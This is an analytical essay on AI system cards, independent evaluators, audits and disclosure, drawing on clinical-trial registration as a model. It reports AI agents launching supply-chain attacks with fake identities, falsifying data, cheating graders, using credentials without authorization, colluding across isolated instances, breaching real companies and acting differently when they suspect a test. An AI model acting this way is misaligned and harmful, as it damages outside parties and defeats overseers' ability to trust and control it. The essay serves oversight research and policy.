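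The public learned all this later than the government did. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that AISI shared its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra with the prime minister before publishing them on 1 December, and that OpenAI had released the model two weeks before that date. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards. That is a good reason not to treat the result as a measure of what customers can do with the product, but businesses that wanted to review their defenses would still have benefited from seeing the findings two weeks sooner.

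### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. OpenAI included AISI's key findings in the system card on 3 September, and AISI published its own post on 28 September, so readers can compare the two accounts.

AISI designed the test after models had attacked real open-source software projects. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so it could not harm real systems. AISI looked for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. The projects Astra could attack were outside the scope of its task.

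In the card, OpenAI reports that Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra created fake identities and made harmless contributions to win developers' trust before trying to add malicious code. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies. AISI's main doubt about the result, also included in the card, is that Astra frequently considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly recognizes a simulation, the test is much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world.

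This is a candid account of a bad result, but the card's section on AISI has no figures for earlier models, so its readers can't tell whether 60 in 499 is an improvement. They would probably assume it is, because OpenAI states in the opening overview that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and stronger at staying within its authorized scope. The overview doesn't mention AISI's finding.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports results from AISI's own post. Astra completed an out-of-bounds supply-chain attack in 29.2% of test runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for GPT-5.5.

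| | OpenAI's card, section on AISI | AISI's post |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's attacks | 60 of 499 runs (12%) | 29.2% of runs |
| With stricter instructions | 2 of 500 runs | "Occasionally" |
| Earlier models' attacks | No figures | Sol 6.3%, GPT-5.5 none |
| Asking permission | Astra often asked | Astra often asked; Sol and GPT-5.5 never did |
| Forms of deception | Fake identities, trust built through harmless contributions | Also fake accounts that disputed accurate security reviews |

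The comparison on permission is to Astra's credit, and readers of the card's AISI section would have missed that too.

The two figures for Astra don't match, and chance can't explain the gap. The 95% interval for 60 out of 499 is about 9.5% to 15.2%. AISI may have run more tests, changed the scenario or counted attacks differently, but Help Net Security doesn't give a reason. Until AISI or OpenAI reconciles the figures, comparing the three models within AISI's post is safer than comparing a rate from the post with one from the card.

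OpenAI had evidence for its claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In its own test with traps in the surrounding infrastructure, Sol attacked in more than half of runs and Astra in none. When OpenAI simulated Astra's work on 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for Sol. But the trap test involved only two planted services, and OpenAI warned in the card that a score of zero was limited evidence about other tasks. AISI tried another task, and the ranking reversed. Astra may still be better aligned on average, but the overview should have included AISI's result.

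People who read only OpenAI's launch announcement saw even less. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, points out that the announcement omitted independent findings that appear in the card.

AISI may not have had the comparison ready by 3 September, since it was still running follow-up experiments. OpenAI could have added it later, but its change log entries from that month contain no mention of the new figures. The entries are for three dates, the last of them the day after AISI's post.

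### What outside evaluators add

The Astra case shows the main benefit of outside testing, which is that someone else decides what to test. Outside specialists can also publish details that a developer condenses. OpenAI mainly reported totals for Irregular's 226 challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
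| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The difficulty labels may therefore be a poor guide to how hard challenges are for models, which readers could not have learned from the totals alone. This is a reason to be careful with any argument that a model is safe because it solved nothing at the highest level.

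Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group that Conrad Stosz chairs. The standard sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes questions about access and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, which helped write it, has published its rules for applying it. Under these rules, SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training and discloses which versions it received. It also chooses its own methods and controls its analysis. If its access was too limited to judge a capability properly, it says so in its public report.

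SecureBio also tries to keep its tests from leaking into training. It keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly checks whether models do worse on them than on the tasks it shares. It gives developers summary scores instead of results for each question, so they can't tune a model to the questions it failed.

### Time, access, payment and publication

Short deadlines are the most visible constraint on outside evaluators. According to NPR, SecureBio had four business days with Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, and also narrowed its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, still only half of what AEF-1 says is often necessary.

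Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time lets evaluators design tests for the specific model, fix faults and run the tests again, but it also takes up the developer's staff time and may delay a release.

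Apollo's work on Astra shows how these limits weaken a result. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo had three days for testing, and Astra's reasoning included references to being tested in 41.1% of samples at one effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. For these reasons, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it couldn't check whether Sol had been equally aware of being tested and used GPT-5.5 for comparison instead. OpenAI included all of this in the card, which lets readers discount the result properly.

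Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for describing what evaluators get:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with the reasoning | Minimal |
| AL2 | Limited access to internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial |
| AL3 | Full access to internal activity, with the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive |

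They believe these levels correspond to the standards in the EU code, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it concretely. They argue that deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability. Even from a short label after an evaluator's name, such as "AL1, four business days", a regulator could learn more about the strength of the check than from a paragraph praising the partnership.

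Developers have good reason to worry about granting deeper access. An evaluator who can retrain a model or study its filters learns things that would help an attacker, and careless testing can cause harm. OpenAI reports that agents went beyond their permitted targets in an evaluation that AISI began in July. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and logs of evaluators' actions. These should reduce the risk considerably, though they take staff time to set up.

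Financial ties can compromise an evaluator even when no one pays for a particular result. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, but it gets free use of their products and early access to their models. It disclosed that this gives it a reason to keep relations cordial, NPR reported. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the findings. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, raises a more obvious concern. Accenture's evaluators will have access similar to that of Anthropic employees, while another part of the firm helps Anthropic promote its products to businesses. The two companies did not address the possible conflict in their press releases.

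Evaluators also depend on developers to invite them back. In August OpenAI promised that government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" would test Astra, which leaves the selection to OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

That imbalance affects what evaluators can publish. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so they can identify confidential business information, but it doesn't let them remove unfavorable results. If it withholds anything, it indicates whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. When disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so nobody takes its findings out of context. These rules are sensible, but a developer that dislikes them can hire another evaluator.

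### The case for secrecy

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives the security argument for limiting what is published in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Details of a biology test can create an *information hazard*, by giving someone facts that help them cause harm, or an *attention hazard*, by alerting them to a possibility they hadn't considered. The forum therefore recommends circulating information widely only when there is high confidence that doing so won't create either hazard. The forum sorts information into three tiers.

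| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, a redacted sample question, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies and selected researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, elicitation techniques |
| 3 | Those responsible for safeguarding against the model's risks | Specific vulnerabilities, private test questions, training data |

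A result can move an item to a different tier. For example, evaluators would normally name the model they tested, but might not if they found a serious weakness that attackers could still exploit.

Much of this secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a working method for getting weapons advice from a named model would help attackers long before it helped a regulator. The forum suggests that developers share details of such a weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

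Placing elicitation in the second tier harms readers more than any other choice, because without it the public can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. The forum acknowledges that many experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation techniques, but it found too little consensus to recommend this. It does suggest that developers could publish the number of hours they spent or their general approach, such as whether the model had tools. Neither fact would help anyone make a weapon, and together they would make it much easier to tell Developer A from Developer B.

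Some experts also told the forum that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Outsiders need the details to check the claim, and the details are less hazardous if it is true. This rule is useful for a regulator because a developer can plausibly cite security for saying little about a model that crossed a threshold, but much less plausibly for one it says is harmless.

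The forum's public tier also discloses more than some of its members have in the past. It includes one sample question from each benchmark, with hazardous details removed. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues scored provided this.

### The unpublished White House framework

The US government may keep even the rules of testing secret. On 4 August 2026, Axios reported that the White House would not publish its updated framework for voluntary testing of frontier models. According to Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the report said the withheld information would include the companies invited to take part, the evaluation criteria, and the "trusted partners" who can get early access to models (*The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Homeland Security News Wire).

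Londoño accepts that the government should classify details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but he sees no such reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a covered model. Without them, independent researchers can't judge whether the testers are competent or their assumptions are sound. People may also suspect political favoritism when the government approves a model or restricts one, as it did by imposing export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

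A developer that knows exactly which tasks its model will face can train it to pass them, which is a better argument for hiding some criteria than the one Londoño answers. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks private for this reason. This risk justifies withholding the questions and perhaps the passing scores, but not the subjects of the tests or the identity of the testers. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade group, recommends making public the research question, general methods and limitations of a biology evaluation. If Axios's report is accurate, the government would disclose less about its testing than the Forum recommends for some of the developers' most sensitive tests.

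Secrecy of this kind would also make system cards harder to interpret. A developer could truthfully write that its model had gone through government testing, but readers would not know what the model had to do to pass.

### Proposals for auditors

Auditors could give the public a verdict based on evidence that has to stay confidential, as they do with company accounts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone can't solve the problem, because many details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to verify developers' safety claims using non-public information, including records of decisions and interviews with staff. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

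Brundage and colleagues mainly propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much an audit can establish. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of one system that relies heavily on information from the company. They consider it the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access, less reliance on the company's statements, and a review of risks across the whole organization. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

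Readers of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 card could mistake METR's work for confirmation of a threshold judgment. That mistake would be harder to make if outside tests came with a stated assurance level and scope. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to expire when those conditions are no longer met, for instance after a major change to the model.

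Auditors would need protection from the pressures that evaluators face now. The proposal includes mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. It leaves open who should pay. Some contributors work for organizations that might do the auditing, including METR and Apollo. They have an interest in the growth of auditing, but they also know the present constraints firsthand.

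The public would still have to trust an auditor's summary, but the auditor could check facts that developers only assert in system cards. With access to the test records, an auditor could confirm that Developer A made ten attempts at each task and Developer B made one, and could publish both numbers without revealing any prompts.

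## Problems that came to light after the report was published

Few readers will get an auditor's access to test records, but anyone can compare a system card with what the model later did. These comparisons are easy to get wrong because a model can cause serious trouble without contradicting its card. Sorting later problems by cause is useful, since each cause needs a different remedy.

| Cause | What happened before publication | Remedy |
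|---|---|---|
| Never tested | The developer had no test for the problem | A new test |
| Tested but not brought out | The developer ran a relevant test, but it was too weak or too unlike real use | Better elicitation or more realistic conditions |
| Found but not reported | Someone at the developer saw the problem, but the report left it out | A duty to disclose, and a way for staff to pass findings on |
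| Outside the report's conditions | The problem arose in a model, version or setting that the report made no claim about | A wider scope, or a clearer statement of limits |

A report is wrong only if it contains a claim that turns out to be false or misleading. Omitting a risk is a gap in coverage, which careful readers could have noticed when the report was published.

### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

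In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

The main cause was that none of the tests OpenAI ran before deployment tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and researchers were working on related issues such as emotional reliance. The tests it did run generally had good results, and a small trial with users went well.

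The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If so, OpenAI might still have missed the problem even if it had tested each change separately for sycophancy.

OpenAI also had a warning from some of its expert testers, who thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off but didn't identify sycophancy as the reason. The company launched the update anyway because trial users liked it, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

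None of this shows that a system card was false. OpenAI described its safety testing in cards only for "big new launches", and it didn't proactively announce this update because it expected the changes to be subtle. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024, each with new training. By April 2025, GPT-4o's card therefore described an earlier version of the model and could not cover behavior that later training had introduced.

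In response, OpenAI restored an older version, added sycophancy tests to its deployment process, and promised to describe known limitations when it announced incremental updates. Publishing a separate card, as it did in August 2026 for the changed versions of GPT-5.6, is a much better way to handle this kind of update.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, according to its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), and published the model's card on 9 July. Two days later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym, the test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The table compares statements in the card with what OpenAI later disclosed, mostly in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

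| In the GPT-5.6 card | What emerged later |
|---|---|
| In testing, Sol and Terra were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" | Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers. An internal model led the attack. Sol agents reproduced one exploit and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset |
| Sol goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though rarely | Sol agents took part in an attack that was no part of their task |
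| An ExploitGym solution counts only if a judge confirms that the model used the intended flaw | The grader in OpenAI's internal version didn't check this |

The first row does not quite show a contradiction. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, so the GPT-5.6 card made no claim about it. Hugging Face also may not have been a "hardened" target in OpenAI's sense, which the company did not define.

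The agents also worked together in a way OpenAI had not intended. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. As a group, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Testing agents in isolation can't measure that ability, however much computing power each one has.

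For Sol, the attack mostly arose outside the card's conditions, though it could also be classed as "tested but not brought out". OpenAI had run Sol for days against widely used, well-protected software. Sol produced no complete attack, which OpenAI treated as evidence against a Critical rating. Sol's smaller part in the July attack doesn't overturn that result. But a reader who took the sentence about hardened targets as reassurance about what OpenAI's models could do to a real company would have been proved wrong within days.

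The card was more useful on Sol's behavior. OpenAI disclosed in it that Sol had used credentials without authorization and destroyed work on machines the user hadn't named. METR had detected so much cheating that it didn't consider its measurement of Sol's abilities robust. The UK AI Security Institute had seen Sol attempt to cheat in 12% of samples, and in one impossible task the model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded during the preview that Sol had an "overeager willingness to blow past user restrictions". Readers had fair warning that Sol might exceed its instructions, though few would have guessed on what scale.

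#### Warning signs and an unresolved discrepancy

The strongest candidate for a problem that was found but not reported dates from May, when one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting unauthorized internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board or its significance. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report shows that it missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

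The events in May occurred while OpenAI was training research models that it didn't plan to release, and the people who wrote the GPT-5.6 card may not have known about them, so it would be unfair to fault the card for leaving them out. The problem is that no public document was due to cover those models. California's law now entitles officials to summaries of the risks of internal use, but the public doesn't see them.

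The discrepancy over ExploitGym matters because some of the successes reported in the card could have come from shortcuts if the grader didn't check whether the model had exploited the intended flaw. The card lists 869 challenges and the August post refers to 898 tasks, so they may describe different versions of the test. Readers can't tell whether the card's scores are affected unless OpenAI specifies which grader produced them.

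OpenAI also disclosed in August that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident. Wijk and colleagues explain that some of ExploitGym's tasks were unintentionally impossible. If all 198 were impossible, a perfect model would score 78%, so a score of 70% would be much closer to the maximum than it appears. The card's description of the test doesn't mention this. Agents stuck on the unsolved tasks also drove much of the misbehavior, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were from this set.

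#### How OpenAI revised its account

In a post on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to a combination of models including Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it added that the pre-release model was an internal research prototype and that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The addition matters to anyone wondering whether OpenAI's next product would be the model that led the attack.

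The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. In July OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, because they wrongly expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating.

OpenAI put dated updates at the top of the July post, so readers can follow most of these changes. The card was harder to use because, in late August, its overview still contained the sentence about hardened targets, with no note about the attack beside it. OpenAI had added material to the card on 3 August, but it was about prompt injection. The sentence may still be defensible as a description of the original tests, but a short note would have helped readers decide how much to rely on it.

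The outside investigation also has limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the incidents during training, and could redact information that wasn't already public. Wijk and colleagues state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, apart from redactions they marked. They had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The account of the missed warnings in May therefore comes only from OpenAI, though the company had little reason to invent facts that made it look worse.

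### Three breaches during Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs. Anthropic found six in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were doing hacking exercises run with Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

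| Model | Availability | Outcome | What the model did when its targets seemed real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Released | Took credentials from one company and reached several hundred rows of its production data, over four runs | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted partners only | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's infrastructure | Persuaded itself that it was in a simulation |
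| Internal research model | Not intended for general release | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reports that the internal model was not meant for general release. This puts it in the same category as the model that led the Hugging Face attack, and no released model's card gave assurances about it.

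For the other two models, the immediate cause was again outside the conditions a card normally covers. Their usual safeguards against misuse were off, and the test environment was faulty. Anthropic argues that the breaches were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models reasonably believed that real systems were part of the exercise.

That defense is persuasive for the early part of each run. It is weaker for Opus 4.7, which recognized in every run that the system was real and kept attacking it. It is also incomplete for Mythos 5, which noted in its reasoning that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. Alignment evaluations are supposed to reveal this kind of behavior. The runs also point to a risk opposite to the usual worry about evaluation awareness, because a model that wrongly believes it is being tested may do real harm when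 it thinks nothing is at stake.

Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may respond better, since only the newest of the three stopped. The evidence is slight because Mythos 5 and the internal model had one run each, in different scenarios. Anthropic warns that the comparison was not controlled.

The share of runs with a breach is just as hard to interpret. It was six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but most of those runs may never have given the model a path to a real system. To estimate how often Claude would attack a real system, readers need to know how many runs had both live internet access and a task that the model struggled to finish inside the test environment.

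Breaches on this scale don't disprove the June card for Mythos 5. Anthropic disclosed there that the model sometimes acted recklessly, and the card's "very low" rating concerned catastrophic harm. But Anthropic treated such incidents as relevant when it later raised the rating to "low" for Fable 5.1, so a reader who opens only the June card needs a pointer to the documents that explain the change.

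Anthropic's disclosure doesn't give a date for every run, so outsiders can't tell which breaches happened before the relevant card was written. They therefore can't tell which breaches the card left out because nobody had found the evidence already in Anthropic's transcripts, and which it left out because they hadn't happened yet.

### Unsanctioned actions in the UK institute's tests

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a related problem, unsanctioned internet actions in 10 of 122 runs. Its count is easier to use than Anthropic's because the total is small and specific. The rate is 8%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 5% to 14% if the runs were independent. This rate should not be applied to ordinary use, because the institute's tests are far more likely than a typical conversation to elicit such actions.

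The finding counts against a system card only if the card covered the same model version and made a claim that the 10 runs contradict. The runs would contradict a claim that the model stays within its permitted limits in difficult hacking tasks, but not a report of low rates of overstepping in ordinary coding work. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol already included the institute's earlier findings about cheating and the security alert, so similar behavior in August would have confirmed the card's warning.

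If a card made no relevant claim, it needs an addition rather than a correction. An incident can also improve later testing, as the institute's supply-chain test of GPT-6 Astra shows.

### A release that tests stopped

Internal tests can also catch a problem before a model's public release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after such tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope and that OpenAI had planned to release it to the public in October. The same broad kind of behavior had caused much trouble in July.

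The decision is good evidence that test results can change what a developer does, even under commercial pressure, but weaker evidence that the tests were thorough. The model may have failed so badly that any reasonable test would have revealed it, or staff may have been more alert after the attack on Hugging Face. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need the results, the limit OpenAI applied, and results from the same tests on GPT-6 Astra.

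Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so a model they hold back may leave much less of a public record. A short report on each shelved model would let outsiders learn from the tests that worked. It would also cover the remaining risk, since a company can keep using a model internally after canceling its release. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never going to be released.

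### Why the cases give no failure rate

The number of these cases doesn't show how often system cards are wrong, because it also depends on what share of errors comes to light. Suppose developers publish 1,000 safety claims in a year and the public learns that five are false. There could be 100 false claims, of which one in 20 came to light, or 10, of which half did.

The number of known failures depends heavily on whether developers look for them. Anthropic found the breaches only because another company's disclosure prompted it to search, and the organizations it managed to reach had not noticed them. A developer that had never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so the problem is unlikely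 to be limited to the two companies with the most publicity.

Successes are even harder to count. If a developer retrains a model before release because of a test result, the card may show only the improved result. If customers supervise a model more closely because of a correct warning in its card that it is reckless, there is no incident to report.

A single case can still prove that a gap exists. The GPT-4o update showed that a company could change a model the public was using without testing for a harm its staff had already discussed. The attack on Hugging Face showed that tests of isolated agents could miss what a group can do, and that a model with no card could harm outsiders. A regulator can ask every developer about these gaps without knowing the failure rate.

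### What a routine for updating cards would require

Developers already correct some cards when they find errors in their own results. Correcting a card for events after release is harder, because the original sentence may still describe the tests accurately but no longer be a good guide to the model.

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the work, The Decoder reports. Such a log would give staff something to check their cards against. To turn it into useful updates, a developer would need:

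- a published list of events that trigger a review, such as a serious incident involving the model, the discovery of a faulty test, or an outside result that conflicts with the card
- a named person who receives incident reports and has the authority to change the card
- a deadline for a first note, with a fuller account to follow
- a dated entry that identifies the model version, keeps the old wording and explains the change
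- a statement on whether the developer has reconsidered its risk rating
- a public place for incidents involving models that have no card

A short deadline for adding a note to a published report is realistic. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were connected to the Hugging Face attack. It published preliminary findings the next day and its full report 36 days after that. It could also have added a note to the GPT-5.6 card on 21 July: "GPT-5.6 Sol took part in an attack on an outside company during an internal evaluation, with production safeguards off. We are reviewing our statement about hardened targets."

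The developer should also publish the outcome when a review leads to no change. If OpenAI had concluded that its statement and rating still held, it could have added a sentence explaining why. Without one, readers can't tell whether anyone has reviewed an unchanged card since its release.

Routine updates could also strengthen the incentive to disclose less, because a developer that looks hard for problems will accumulate more entries. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A regulator could reduce the incentive by requiring every developer to report how many evaluation runs it searched, what it looked for, and how. Readers could then tell whether an empty log followed a search of 141,006 runs or no search.

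## Clinical trial registration as a model for reporting AI evaluations

Medical research had incomplete public records long before AI development did. Doctors could read the drug trials published in journals, but nobody outside the drug agencies had a full list of the trials companies had run. Laws and journal rules now require researchers to register many trials publicly at the start, and several studies have measured how much this helps.

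### Unpublished trials and switched outcomes

A trial can mislead doctors if nobody publishes it, or if the published version hides what the researchers set out to measure. Suppose they planned to judge a heart drug by the number of deaths, found no difference, and then presented a drop in blood pressure as the main result. This is *outcome switching*, and it can make a failed trial look like a success even if every number is accurate.

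Companies seeking US approval for a drug must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, including the failures. This let outsiders measure how selective publication had distorted the evidence on antidepressants. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical literature. The files covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

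| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared successful, while the FDA counted 38 successes among 74 trials (51%). The drugs' measured benefit was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

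### Four remedies

Medicine's first remedy was trial registration. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers enter a trial's purpose, design and planned outcomes. Researchers are supposed to register before the first patient joins, so that results can't influence the plan. By 2005, leading medical journals had made registration a condition of publication.

The second was a named *primary outcome*, the measure researchers will use to judge the trial. They also have to specify when they will record it, because a drug may seem to work at week 4 but not at week 8.

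A 2007 US law then required the sponsors of certain trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last patient's final measurement for the primary outcome, whether or not a journal published them. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for missing the deadline.

The last remedy is CONSORT, a checklist for writing up trials that dates from 1996. Researchers should report every outcome they planned and disclose any change they made after the trial began, "with reasons". A CONSORT diagram also shows the number of participants at each stage, so readers can see how many dropped out.

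### What registration changed

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

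Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had not declared a primary outcome, they could have presented that benefit as the main result.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. Registration became universal in their sample while other things were also changing, such as routine care for heart patients, so the study can't separate the effects. Their table also shows that 12 of the 25 later trials started before 1997, so some of these were probably registered after they had begun enrolling patients.

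Other comparisons of registered and unregistered trials disagree with each other. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* found that 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) reported favorable results, compared with 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). But *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, a study of new cancer drugs, found that registered trials were as likely as unregistered ones to favor the drug.

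A registered plan is of little use if nobody compares it with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals were on CONSORT's list of supporters. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without disclosing the additions.

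Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. The *New England Journal* argued that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but this had taken the researchers between one and seven hours per trial.

The law on posting results had a similar weakness. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked all 4,209 trials due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them (41%) and either on time or late for 2,686 (64%). Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31%. The researchers estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines but found no sign that it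 had imposed any.

Reporting of antidepressant trials has nevertheless improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up to an earlier study of the same title, covers 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs. The published results still overstated the drugs' benefit, but by roughly half as much as before.

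Registration seems to have helped most where someone with authority was paying attention. The heart institute was directly involved in running nearly 80% of its later trials, whereas the journals in COMPare did not act on most discrepancies. None of these studies isolated the effect of checking, so this is an inference, but it suggests that an AI registry may not work without staff to check it.

### The equivalent for an AI evaluation

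Each remedy has a fairly direct counterpart.

| In medicine | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Register before the first patient enrolls | Register the test, the elicitation plan and the budget before the first scored run |
| Name the primary outcome | Name the score that would rule the capability out, and how to count attempts and refusals |
| Post the results of registered trials within a year | Report every registered test by the day of release, including any the developer abandoned |
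| Disclose changes and account for participants | Explain each deviation and account for every run, including those that crashed |

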